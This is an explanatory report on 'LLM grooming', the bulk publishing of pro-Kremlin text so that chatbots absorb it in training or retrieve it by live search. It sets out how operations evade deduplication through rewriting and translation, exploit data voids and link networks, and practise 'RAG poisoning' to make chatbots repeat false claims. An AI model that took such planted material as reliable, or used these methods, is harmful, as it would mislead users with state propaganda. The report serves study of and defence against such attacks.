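# The low cost of seeding Kremlin narratives into AI chatbots, as described in Pavel Gurov's November 2026 report

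## What Gurov reported and how a web page reaches a chatbot's answer

In November 2026 Pavel Gurov reported on the seeding of Kremlin propaganda into leading AI models, and the outlet Delo gave the cost in its headline as "for 50 cents". Searches in English, Russian, Ukrainian and Slovenian found neither the report nor the article, so it is unclear who Gurov is, which models and narratives the report covers, whether and how he tested them, and what the 50 cents paid for. It is also unclear whether this Delo is the Slovenian daily or the Ukrainian business site of the same name.

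LLM grooming is the practice of publishing text in bulk so that large language models (LLMs) will absorb it in training or find it by search. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on them. Many people now read a chatbot's answer, or the AI summary above search results, instead of opening several links and comparing them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) puts "zero click" searches, in which the user opens no result, at 60%. Anyone who can influence the AI's answer therefore reaches readers who will never look at the page behind it.

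LLM grooming drew wide attention in early 2025 because of findings about the Pravda network, a group of websites in dozens of languages that automatically republish pro-Kremlin material. That February the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network probably served more to manipulate AI systems than to reach human readers. In March NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) describes both findings.

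By the autumn of 2026 warnings of this kind were common. Mukhina (2026) reports in *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare* that Ukraine's drone chief spoke of millions of fake articles that lead chatbots to present Kremlin narratives as fact. At the end of November Boliński (2026) wrote in *Kreml, Hasbara i chatboty* ("The Kremlin, Hasbara and chatbots") that Russian and Israeli propaganda factories turn out thousands of articles a day, from which chatbots draw their answers. Such figures measure output, and neither they nor a price per text can show how much of that output reaches a model or what the model then does with it.

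Re: Russia, an analytical project on Russian politics, distinguishes "scaling lies", the use of AI to generate propaganda on an industrial scale, from LLM grooming, the corruption of the models themselves. Propagandists can do either without the other, for example by writing text for chatbots by hand or by using AI to generate posts meant only for people on social media.

"Seeding into a model" is also ambiguous. Meduza's headline refers to the network flooding "training data", while the NewsGuard passage quoted in the same article concerns "retrieved data", the pages a chatbot fetches to answer a user's question. The two routes differ in speed, obstacles and remedies. Russian planners appear to want both. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that internal papers of the Social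 Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company that runs influence campaigns linked to the Kremlin, describe sites meant to sway both search engines and chatbots.

### One claim, and the training route

The Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda body under European Union sanctions, was created by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. It was the source of the false claim that high-ranking Ukrainian officials were involved in a large cryptocurrency-mining network at state power plants. A 2026 study by the British think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) ("Research"), found a chatbot confirming this claim. To see how the two routes differ, suppose that the Foundation's article is on a website and nobody has yet asked a chatbot about it.

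Before a model can be trained on an article, a crawler has to download it. A crawler is a program that downloads a page, adds the links on it to a queue, and moves on to the next address. A page that no other page links to, and that no site map lists, may never enter the queue. Developers run their own crawlers and also use public collections such as Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web snapshots. Either way, the crawler saves the page as it was that day, and later correcting or deleting the page does not change the saved copy.

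Most of what a crawler saves never reaches a model. Software strips out menus and advertisements, identifies the language, and discards pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of spam. Developers may also block whole domains, and many score each page with a classifier, a small model that estimates how closely a text resembles good writing. Because these filters mainly measure form, a fluent article about an invented mining racket can score as well as one about a real racket. Blocking the domain is therefore the main defense against such articles, but it fails as soon as the same text appears on an unlisted domain.

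Deduplication comes next, and it bears directly on what bulk publishing can achieve. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a common method breaks each article into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compares the two sets of runs, A and B, by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The top of the fraction is the number of runs that both articles contain, and the bottom is the number of distinct runs in either. An article of 500 words has 496 such runs. If a second site republishes it with a new opening and 450 runs still match, the similarity is 450 / (496 + 496 − 450), or about 0.83. A developer who removes duplicates above 0.8 keeps one of the two. If someone rewrites the article and only 50 runs match, the similarity falls to about 0.05 and both versions stay. A translation also stays, because it shares almost no runs with its original.

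Deduplication can therefore reduce a thousand verbatim copies to a handful of training examples but leave nearly all of a thousand rewritten versions. The number of articles an operation publishes is a poor measure of its presence in the training data without knowing how much the articles differ. Some developers deduplicate each crawl separately, so an article removed as a copy from one snapshot can reappear in the next.

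The model then trains on the remaining text. It processes the text in tokens (a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The training program adjusts the model's many billions of numerical weights to reduce the total penalty. Training on one article about mining at power plants makes that article's wording slightly more probable. Every other text on Ukrainian officials, power plants or Russian disinformation has the same effect on the probability of its own wording, and the collections used to train leading models run to trillions of words.

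Training on the article leaves a small change in the model's weights, with no reliable record of the page that caused it. If a user later asks about mining at Ukrainian power plants and the chatbot answers from its weights alone, the answer may repeat the claim, deny it, or mix it with something else, and it will have no link that an outsider could trace. Developers also train their models further on example conversations and ratings of answers, which can make a chatbot more cautious about contested stories regardless of what the crawl contained. The whole process takes months, and the result lasts until the developer replaces the model.

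There is serious research on this route. In *ИИ* ("AI"), Albats (2026) interviewed the New York University professor Joshua Tucker about his team's paper in *Nature* on who shapes what language models learn. The paper's main case is China, where the state controls a large domestic press and can restrict its competitors. A Russian operator planting pages in English, German or Latvian lacks that advantage, so the paper is better evidence that state media can affect what models learn than that pages planted abroad do.

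### The live-search route

The other route, live web search, can take the same article from publication to answer in days or less. In this method, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the chatbot fetches current web pages to answer a question. When a user asks whether Ukrainian officials mine cryptocurrency at state power plants, the software first checks whether the question calls for a search. If it does, the model writes one or more short queries, such as "Ukraine officials crypto mining power plants". A search engine returns a ranked list of results, and the software opens a few of them, shortens them and adds the extracts to the model's input alongside the user's question. The model then uses this input to write an answer, usually with links.

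The Foundation's article influences the answer only because the model is given its text while answering; the model's weights don't change. For the software to open the article, it must be in the search index and rank high enough. Rank depends on how well the page matches the query, which other sites link to it, how recent it is and how the search company rates the domain. A page telling an invented story has an advantage in matching the query, because few other pages contain the story's unusual combination of words. The page may face almost no competition in a data void, where reliable outlets have published little or nothing on the subject. According to Ridl, a site for analysis of Russian affairs, the algorithm falls back on whatever is available when reliable data is scarce.

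This is how the mining claim got through. InternetUA reports that a model from the French company Mistral confirmed it, using the Foundation's material as its source. The Demos researchers describe a related technique called "RAG poisoning", which involves placing false material on sites that look trustworthy so that chatbots with web search will treat it as reliable. The technique targets how search engines and models judge a source, so one well-chosen site could in principle be more effective than many poor ones.

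The steps of the live-search route multiply. The chance that a planted page leads a chatbot to repeat its claim is roughly

P(repeat) = P(search) × P(retrieve) × P(use) × P(accept)

where each factor is conditional on the ones before it: the chatbot searches, the software opens the planted page, the model draws on it, and the answer presents the claim as true. Take purely illustrative values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The product is 0.054, or about one answer in nineteen. Raise the retrieval factor to 0.9, as might happen when no other page covers the subject, and the product rises to about 0.12. More pages mainly raise the odds of retrieval. They may also help with acceptance, if several sites seem to confirm one another, but that factor depends heavily on how the developer has trained the model and on what else the search turns up.

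The sources a chatbot cites can depend strongly on the language of the question. In a study published in November 2026, Jan Fillies, Gundars Bergmanis-Korāts and Päivi Tampere of the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga put 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary elections to four AI applications in Latvian, Russian and English. Over ten weeks around the vote of 3 October, they collected 18,263 responses, an average of about 28 for each combination of question, language and application. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that 34.6% of the Russian-language responses cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. For sources that such states own outright, the figures were 17.8%, 6.6% and 1.4%.

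The most likely explanation is that a question in Russian leads to a query in Russian, and Russian state outlets publish a large part of what such a query can find. If so, much of the difference comes from the amount of ordinary state media in Russian, and covert planting may have little to do with it.

The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots refer to Russian sources. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, tested ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025. According to The Insider, an independent Russian investigative outlet, the chatbots referred to Russian sources in 11% of cases when questions were neutral, 18% when they were biased and 24% when they were openly manipulative. The effect was largest for ChatGPT, whose rate was almost three times as high for manipulative questions as for neutral ones. Topic had an effect of similar size. Questions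 on Ukrainian conscription and on perceptions of NATO led to Russian sources 28.5% of the time, compared with 10% or less for questions on war crimes or refugees. Leading questions probably raise the rate because their loaded terms can pass into the search query and match pages that use them.

Legal bans have only a partial effect. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, but Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users access to content from sanctioned Russian state media, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) covered the same weakness in July. Remedies can work quickly when a chatbot searches the web live. A developer who excludes a domain from search results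 removes its pages from the next answer, and a newspaper that debunks the mining story gives the next search a more accurate source to find. Neither step removes the story from a model that has already learned it in training.

An outsider can often tell whether a claim came from live search or from training. A link in the answer suggests live search, as does any claim about an event later than the model's training data. If the claim still appears with web search off, it probably came from training, although the model may also have generated a plausible falsehood without any planted page. The answer containing the mining claim linked to the Foundation's material, so it came from live search, but it is unknown whether the same text is also in some model's training data.

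### Repeating, citing and rebutting

A planted page can show up in an answer in several ways, and studies differ in which ones they count. Here, a chatbot *repeats* a false claim when it states the claim as true, *cites* a source when it links to a page that carries the claim, and *rebuts* the claim when it tells the user that the claim is false. One answer can do more than one of these. Mistral's model both repeated the mining claim and cited the Foundation. Another chatbot might both cite and rebut, by linking to the same page but explaining that Prigozhin created the organisation behind it and that the story is untrue. An answer that gives the story as fact with no link repeats it without citing anything, and is the hardest of these for a reader to catch.

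The Global Disinformation Index also holds that a link to a hostile site need not be a problem if the answer names the source clearly and, where appropriate, debunks the claim. Its researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their answers on contested matters (128 answers each). But when the Index released the study on 12 October 2026, it said the models only "on occasion" repeated Kremlin narratives "in their own voice", with no context or rebuttal. The two descriptions are easiest to reconcile if these rates also include answers that named the source or added some context. Because the researchers deliberately chose poorly covered subjects, the rates do not apply to ordinary questions about the war.

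Demos sorted 3,000 answers from five models into finer categories. About one in six supported or amplified the Foundation's claims, 31% used its narratives without mentioning where they came from, and 52% directly rebutted them. Whether the 31% count as failures is open to dispute. The failure rate is about 17% if only endorsements count, but nearly half if unattributed narratives are included on the grounds that they mislead readers just as well. The higher figure seems closer to what a user experiences, though it probably includes some answers that borrowed a framing without asserting anything false.

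OpenAI pointed out in response to the Demos study, among other things, that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources and cites them openly. That is a fair answer to a complaint about hidden sources, but citations are less helpful to users who never open the links.

The Insider and Ridl describe the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's overall result of 18% differently. According to The Insider, 18% of responses cited Russian government sources, sites linked to Russian intelligence or platforms involved in disinformation operations. According to Ridl, 18% showed traces of pro-Kremlin narratives or direct links to relevant sources. Ridl's description is broader because it includes answers that repeat a narrative without linking to any source. Neither description gives the share of answers that contained false claims, and both would include an answer that links to RT to report what the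 Russian government claims.

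## How pro-Kremlin text is produced and published in bulk

Pages published by pro-Kremlin operations differ most in how much human work goes into each one. The cheap operations use software to copy and translate other people's posts around the clock, while an expensive one pays researchers on another continent to write original reports for an institute they believe is genuine. Few of the operations' budgets are public, so this section orders them by labour, which is only a rough guide to price.

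### Automated republishing: the Pravda network

The French government agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) covers 193 sites. The oldest group dates back to 2013 and has 147 sites named after Russian and Ukrainian places. Another 41 sites, aimed at Russian speakers in Ukrainian cities, appeared in 2022. The last five opened in June 2023 for readers in Western countries, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. All five have "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their addresses, which gave the network its name. They shared a server in Russia and the same page code. They also used the same browser icon as the Ukrainian-city sites, which let the agency connect the groups.

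None of the sites published original material. Software copied text from the social media accounts of Russian or pro-Russian figures (mostly on Telegram), from Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and from the official sites of local institutions. Translation software converted any text that was in another language. Some of the results suggest nobody read them before publication. One French article, translated from a Russian TASS report, called Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, "The Column", because her surname in Russian is spelled the same as the word for "column". Some videos still had Cyrillic titles.

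Between 23 June and 19 September 2023, the five Western sites published 152,464 articles, about 1,700 a day, or roughly one every four minutes on each site. The English site published 1,734 on its busiest day. The French site's Telegram channel posted at every hour of the day but never more than nine times in an hour, which suggests that a program was posting on a schedule.

People still choose what the software copies. VIGINUM listed the 20 French-language Telegram channels that the French site used most, excluding Russian state media. Some of the site's sources were tiny, and one channel with 474 subscribers was only two months old when the site opened, so somebody had gone looking for it. Once the sources are chosen and the sites are running, an extra article costs almost nothing to produce. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a fact-checking network, reached a similar view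 before the 2024 European elections. Its *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* describes an operation running "with relative ease and large amounts of automation".

The company behind the sites is TigerWeb, a web developer in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *French security agency reveals Russian propaganda network*, VIGINUM concluded that TigerWeb played a central role in creating and administering them. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), gives supporting evidence from web archives. Two early sites, for Crimea and Sochi, had displayed the firm's logo, and the Crimean site had left a customer review about ordering a news aggregator. The review suggests that TigerWeb began as a contractor, but it does not show who was paying. The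 European Union sanctioned the company and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in 2025, but the network kept operating. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes it as a way for sanctioned Russian outlets to reach foreign readers they have otherwise lost.

Counts of the network's size vary because researchers disagree about which sites belong to it. The American Sunlight Project treats the Pravda sites as one part of a larger Portal Kombat network that also includes the two older groups, while others use the names interchangeably. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) gives roughly 90 sites and more than 6 million articles published since 2014. The best available estimate of yearly output is the American Sunlight Project's February 2025 figure of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year, which its researchers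 thought was probably too low.

DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* counts 3.7 million articles, but for Ukraine it includes only one site and leaves out the city sites and earlier versions of the operation. France is the target of the most articles (394,400), followed by Germany (376,700) and Ukraine (270,300). Moldova, with fewer than three million people, is the target of 244,700, far more per person than France.

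Very few people read this material. In November 2023 the five Western sites drew about 154,000 visits, or roughly three per new article at the previous summer's publishing rate. The American Sunlight Project found that the network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. EDMO thought the operation might be weak, or might be a trial run to test how authorities would react. The American Sunlight Project took the lack of readers as a sign that the sites exist mainly for machines. Low traffic fits all these explanations, and it would also fit a contractor who is paid by volume.

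Search results offer somewhat better evidence of a purpose. VIGINUM found that the French site appeared near the top for narrow searches tied to current events, but not for broad ones such as "France Ukraine". In October 2023, it was Google's first result for "leader palestine syndicate". Chatbots that search the web often send narrow queries like this, although the sites already ranked well for them before live search was common in chatbots. The Government of Slovenia's *The network of fake Pravda sites* (2025) notes that the sites list no editorial office and do not appear in the official media register. A human reader might notice that, but a ranking program may give it little or no weight.

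Deduplication of training data will remove many of the network's copies that stay in the original language, but it leaves the translations. Publishing in dozens of languages may therefore add more to the network's presence in training data than publishing millions of articles does.

### AI-written sites posing as local news

John Mark Dougan is a former US Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016 after the FBI raided his home over an alleged leak of confidential information about local officials. According to NewsGuard, he runs about 300 websites with Russian ties, which have published dozens of false claims about Ukraine. The EU has sanctioned him for spreading disinformation.

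Sites of this type imitate local newspapers. Each has a plausible masthead and a steady supply of ordinary news, which a language model rewrites from real outlets, often with a political slant. The operators place an invented story among these articles, and other accounts can then share it as though a small-town paper had broken it. The rewriting costs little, and unlike plain copying, it helps keep the articles from being removed as duplicates.

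The invented stories take more effort. Dougan is often mentioned alongside Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staged videos. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) cites a NewsGuard count of 44 false claims from Storm-1516 since August 2023, with output rising each year. One was a video of supposed Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump, which someone had to devise, cast and film. There are few such claims compared with the roughly 300 websites, which suggests that most of the text on such sites is filler around a few labor-intensive fabrications.

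The cheap methods can also spread material produced by the more expensive ones. When chatbots repeated the effigy story in a March 2025 NewsGuard audit, they cited articles from the Pravda network, which had evidently picked it up at no extra cost. An accurate estimate of the story's cost would have to include the filming as well as the copying.

How much of this Dougan controls is in dispute. He denies any ties to the Russian government. When NewsGuard asked him about 139 French-language sites that spread false claims about President Emmanuel Macron, he replied, "I've never heard of those sites", and added that he had no doubt they were accurate.

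### False encyclopedias, media outlets and think tanks

The Social Design Agency appears to have had a more ambitious plan, called "Project 2026", to build reference sites modelled on Wikipedia, along with media outlets and think tanks that would cite or support the same narratives. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes the plan using 73 leaked files that Bloomberg reviewed, which date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include proposals, chats and screenshots. The Armenian outlet Fact Investigation Platform had already reported on some of the files.

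The files are probably genuine. Most carry no logo, but European officials and researchers who saw them thought their content and style matched earlier leaks. Bloomberg's reporters checked 42 websites that appear in screenshots of the operation's publishing software. Historical records of internet addresses confirmed that all 42 had existed, almost all on a single address in Russia that also appears in the documents. A forger would have found that hard to arrange. The documents may still contain inflated claims, since a contractor has reason to exaggerate when reporting to its client.

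The largest number in the leak concerns Germany. A planning document dated 15 January 2026 lists 200,000 web pages as already created, but it doesn't name the sites, so outsiders can't check the figure. It also sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. It is unclear what "train" means here. The agency has no access to the training of commercial models, so the word may refer to placing pages where crawlers will find them, or perhaps to feeding articles to chatbots in conversation, which would not normally change the answers other users get.

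At the German figure of 100 articles a month, editors would need more than 160 years to work through 200,000 pages. Nearly all of the pages must therefore be text that nobody at the agency has edited, most likely copied from Wikipedia, whose licence allows reuse. Software can easily copy that many articles. People work on the hundred or so pages a month that carry the message, and the rest make the site look like an encyclopedia.

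The Armenian proposal was dated 14 April 2026, ahead of the country's vote on 7 June. Under the plan, the agency would clone Wikipedia, track which pages attracted the most readers, and insert its own narratives into those pages through links and blocks of information. One page would accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. The proposal promised 5,000 visitors a day within three months and called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection.

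Bloomberg's reporters found three sites that fit this description. All three dated from January, shared one internet address and carried pages on Armenia copied from Russian-language Wikipedia. A company registered in Delaware with an office in Turkey hosted at least one of them. The provider suspended all three on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won a decisive victory despite Russian efforts to spread false stories about him. The sites had existed for about three months before the date on the proposal, so either the document describes work already under way or the sites belong to a related project. The evidence linking them to the agency is circumstantial but fairly strong. Websites run by SNG-Media, which a leaked brochure says works with the agency, credit images to one of the three clones, even though the images are available elsewhere.

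Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that such a clone could succeed. He told Bloomberg that copycats can take a snapshot of the encyclopedia but cannot keep it up to date without a large body of editors. This is a strong objection if the aim is to win over readers, but a snapshot is enough to get into a crawler's archive. The objection matters more for live search, because search engines often rank fresh pages higher and can already return the original Wikipedia.

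The think tanks in the leak require more skill. A site calling itself the World Center for Strategic Studies rewrites articles from established journals so that they support Kremlin talking points. One of its lead pieces summarises a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concludes that Europe faces a political and economic crisis, a conclusion the original does not reach. A reader or chatbot that checked the reference would find a real paper by real researchers, and would discover the change only by comparing the two texts carefully.

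All of this requires a good deal of administration. In the chats, Kremlin official Sofia Zakharova discusses funding and approvals, and in July 2024 she was still waiting for a go-ahead from "SVK", probably the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko. The agency also pays people to spread stories. In its own review of a fabricated report that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought his mother two apartments in Dubai, it attributes 10 million of 86 million views to 19 "project contractors". A price per article would probably leave out the cost of managers, editors and contractors.

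### Front institutes

The International Burke Institute presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted the Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the Institute as an elaborate front. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked, all linked to the Institute's experts on its website, were copied from elsewhere on the internet. They traced one, on migration governance, to the Migration Policy Institute in Washington. The Burke Institute had attributed it to an Australian professor of food science and included her photograph.

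The Institute's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that promoted the articles. They did not use it to write the articles, though OpenAI cannot rule out that another company's model wrote some of the text. Some pages seem to be machine translations of a draft by a Slavic speaker. A piece about Germany refers to the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light" where a German would write "Ampel". The Institute's most original product was an index of national sovereignty that portrayed Russia favourably. It used the index as the basis for hostile reports about France, Germany and the EU.

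The operators mostly manufactured a reputation for the Institute. Its website claimed well-known scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts. Brandt, in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, adds that the site listed at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of the Institute. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the Institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. After *Le Monde* covered the allegations, *The Jerusalem Post* reported that the Institute rejects them.

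The Institute's posts drew few views, although its associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A site with recognised names and real scholarship under false bylines is close to what the Demos researchers meant by "RAG poisoning", though OpenAI doesn't describe the project as an attempt to influence chatbots.

Six weeks later, OpenAI exposed a costlier front, the Social Research Center, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. Russian operators appear to have run the Center through an invented director called Mia Clark. Publicly, it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Its employees in Latin America apparently did not know who they worked for. They did research in good faith and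 produced much of what the Center published.

The operators' own prompts give clues to the operation's cost. They used ChatGPT to write internal reports discussing wage scales and hiring and firing decisions, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the recruits interviewed experts and compiled reports. Unlike the Pravda network, this operation needs paid hours for every article, so doubling its output would roughly double its wage bill.

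The operators used AI for some propaganda, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but this was a minority of their work. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. OpenAI rated the whole operation 5 on a six-point impact scale, the highest rating it had given, but placed the Burke Institute at the lower end of category 3. The higher rating reflects news coverage and official reactions, and the Center's research reports may have contributed little to it. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their internal reports are not reliable evidence of their influence.

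### How links lend such pages standing

A planted page gains standing when other sites link to it. Search engines have long counted links as votes of confidence. Google's original formula, PageRank, makes this precise. In the version where an average page scores 1, the score of page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d) + d × Σ PR(q) / L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. If a newspaper article scores 100 and contains 50 links, it adds 0.85 × 100 / 50, or 1.7, to the score of each page it links to. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15. If it also contains 50 links, it adds about 0.0026 to the score of each page it links to, so it would take links from more than 600 such pages to match one link from the newspaper article.

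A network with millions of pages can easily supply 600. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that Russian operators hope to break search engines by flooding them with pages that refer to one another. Search companies have responded by trying to detect and discount links among sites controlled by the same operator, and modern ranking uses many signals besides links. A link from an independent site is worth more because it is harder to arrange.

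ISD researchers found 919 sites outside the Pravda network that had linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. They examined one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. Of these pages, 81% treated the Pravda article as a credible source, and 11% acknowledged its Russian origin without mentioning an influence operation. Another 5% had the link only in a marginal place such as a comment section, and 3% explained what the network was.

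More than three-quarters of the linking pages were on commentary sites, including personal blogs. But articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes also linked to the network as though it were an ordinary source, and The Washington Post and Newsweek noted only its Russian origin. In all, 34 sites with over a million visits a month treated its articles as reliable. About 40% of the linking pages mentioned Russia or Ukraine in their headlines, which led ISD to suggest that writers come across Pravda articles while searching for sources on those subjects. If that is right, the network's volume does help it get cited, because a hurried writer is more likely to find a page that fits.

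PageRank counts a link regardless of why it was made, so an article that debunks a Pravda story can raise the story's rank by linking to it, as ISD warns. Fact-checkers can partly avoid this with the "nofollow" tag, which marks a link as one that search engines should not credit. Wikipedia applies the tag to external links by default. The ISD study does not report which links carried the tag or measure whether any Pravda page rose in search results because of them.

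ISD also reports that pages treating the network as credible drew more than 22,000 reactions on social media, against roughly 9,500 for pages exposing it, and concludes that the exposing pages were less popular. But about 245 of the 303 pages in the sample treated the network as credible, and only about nine exposed it. The exposing pages therefore averaged around 1,050 reactions each, compared with around 90 for those that treated it as credible. Readers seem quite willing to share an explanation of the network when somebody publishes one.

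In December 2023 VIGINUM noticed that a user had added two articles from the French Pravda site to a French Wikipedia entry on the Red Sea, one day after the entry was created. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst later searched more widely. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, links to the network have grown exponentially on Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, which users add to misleading posts. A Wikipedia citation may do little for a page's search rank because of the nofollow tag. But developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so if an editor adds a Pravda claim to an entry's text, the claim can reach a model even when the developer has blocked every Pravda site.

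## What fifty cents could be the price of

Neither Gurov nor Delo is known to have defined what the 50 cents buys, so it could be the price of several different things. The currency hardly matters, since euro cents are worth only slightly more than American ones, but what is being bought matters a lot. Fifty cents would be a high price for having a language model write one article and a believable one for a short comment written by a person. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic paid a local journalist 100 times as much for each article.

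| What 50 cents might buy | What the figure would include | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Generating one article | The fee for using a language model | Staff, domains, hosting, promotion, translation into further languages |
| Generating and publishing one article | The model's fee, translation, and a share of staff, domains and hosting | Usually promotion, and often the replacement of blocked sites |
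| Placing one article on someone else's site | The payment to a journalist or outlet | The people who recruit journalists, brief them and deliver the money |
| One social media post or comment | A few minutes of a worker's time | Fake accounts, software that hides the user's location, managers |
| One planted narrative | Inventing the story, staging any evidence, publishing and spreading it | The standing network of sites and accounts, if another budget pays for it |

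### Generating the text

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, with one price for the text a customer sends in and a higher one for the text the model writes. An English article of 800 words is about 1,070 tokens. If the model is rewriting an existing article, the original and the instructions might add 1,500 tokens of input. The cost in dollars is then

cost = (1,500 × p_in + 1,070 × p_out) / 1,000,000

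where p_in and p_out are the prices per million tokens of input and output.

In August 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, which gives 1.3 cents per article. Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the most expensive models on sale, cost $15 and $75, or about 10 cents per article. With GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's cheapest version, an article cost a twentieth of a cent. These prices are more than a year old, but the comparison with 50 cents does not depend on exact prices. Even with free input, output would have to cost about $470 per million tokens for one article to cost 50 cents.

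Reasoning, the choice of language and translation can all raise the cost. Many models reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for that reasoning as output, so 3,000 tokens of it would add 3 cents at GPT-5's 2025 price. Languages other than English often need more tokens per word. Translation multiplies the cost, and at 1.3 cents a version, 50 cents would pay for one story in about 40 languages. The 50-cent figure could then cover generation alone, but only if the headline writer counted all the translations as a single item.

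### Generating and publishing it

Publishing brings in costs that hardly change with the number of articles, such as servers, domain names and a developer's salary. Let F be these fixed costs per month, N the number of articles published in the month, and v the extra cost of one more article. The unit cost c, meaning the money spent to produce and publish one item, is

c = v + F/N

Suppose F is $20,000, N is 500,000 and v is 1 cent. F and v are assumptions, meant to represent a small technical team using a cheap model. Each article's share of the fixed costs is 4 cents, so the unit cost is 5 cents and the monthly bill is $25,000. Doubling the output to a million articles adds only $5,000 and lowers the unit cost to 3 cents. Halving it to 250,000 saves $2,500 and raises the unit cost to 9 cents.

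The same team's cost per article could therefore vary widely with how much it publishes. With F and v unchanged, an article costs 50 cents if the team publishes about 41,000 a month and $10 if it publishes 2,000. Fifty cents an article could describe a medium-sized automated operation or a very large one with a much bigger staff.

For the Pravda network, 50 cents looks too high. The American Sunlight Project's estimate of 3.6 million articles a year, or 300,000 a month, gives a unit cost of 7.7 cents on the assumptions above. The true value of v is probably below 1 cent, because the network's software copies other people's articles. For Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT*, reporters posed as a Tallinn resident willing to spread Russian propaganda and wrote to the network's editorial office to ask about working conditions. Nobody replied, which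 is weak evidence that the network does not need writers.

The network's average would reach 50 cents only if its fixed costs were about $147,000 a month, enough to pay nearly 50 people $3,000 each. Reposting Telegram channels with software should not take that many people. But a contractor can charge well above what the work costs, and a client in Moscow may have no easy way to tell. If Gurov's figure came from an invoice or a budget proposal, it could include a large profit.

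At 50 cents each, 3.6 million articles would cost $1.8 million a year, and the 6 million that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted since 2014 would have cost $3 million altogether. A government could easily afford either sum, so the totals do not rule out the 50-cent figure.

The Social Design Agency's 200,000 German pages would cost $100,000 at the same rate. That is a believable contract price for the whole German site, but fifty cents is too high to be the cost of each page, since software can copy a Wikipedia page for a tiny fraction of a cent. Most of the money would have to go on the few pages that people edit and on getting them noticed.

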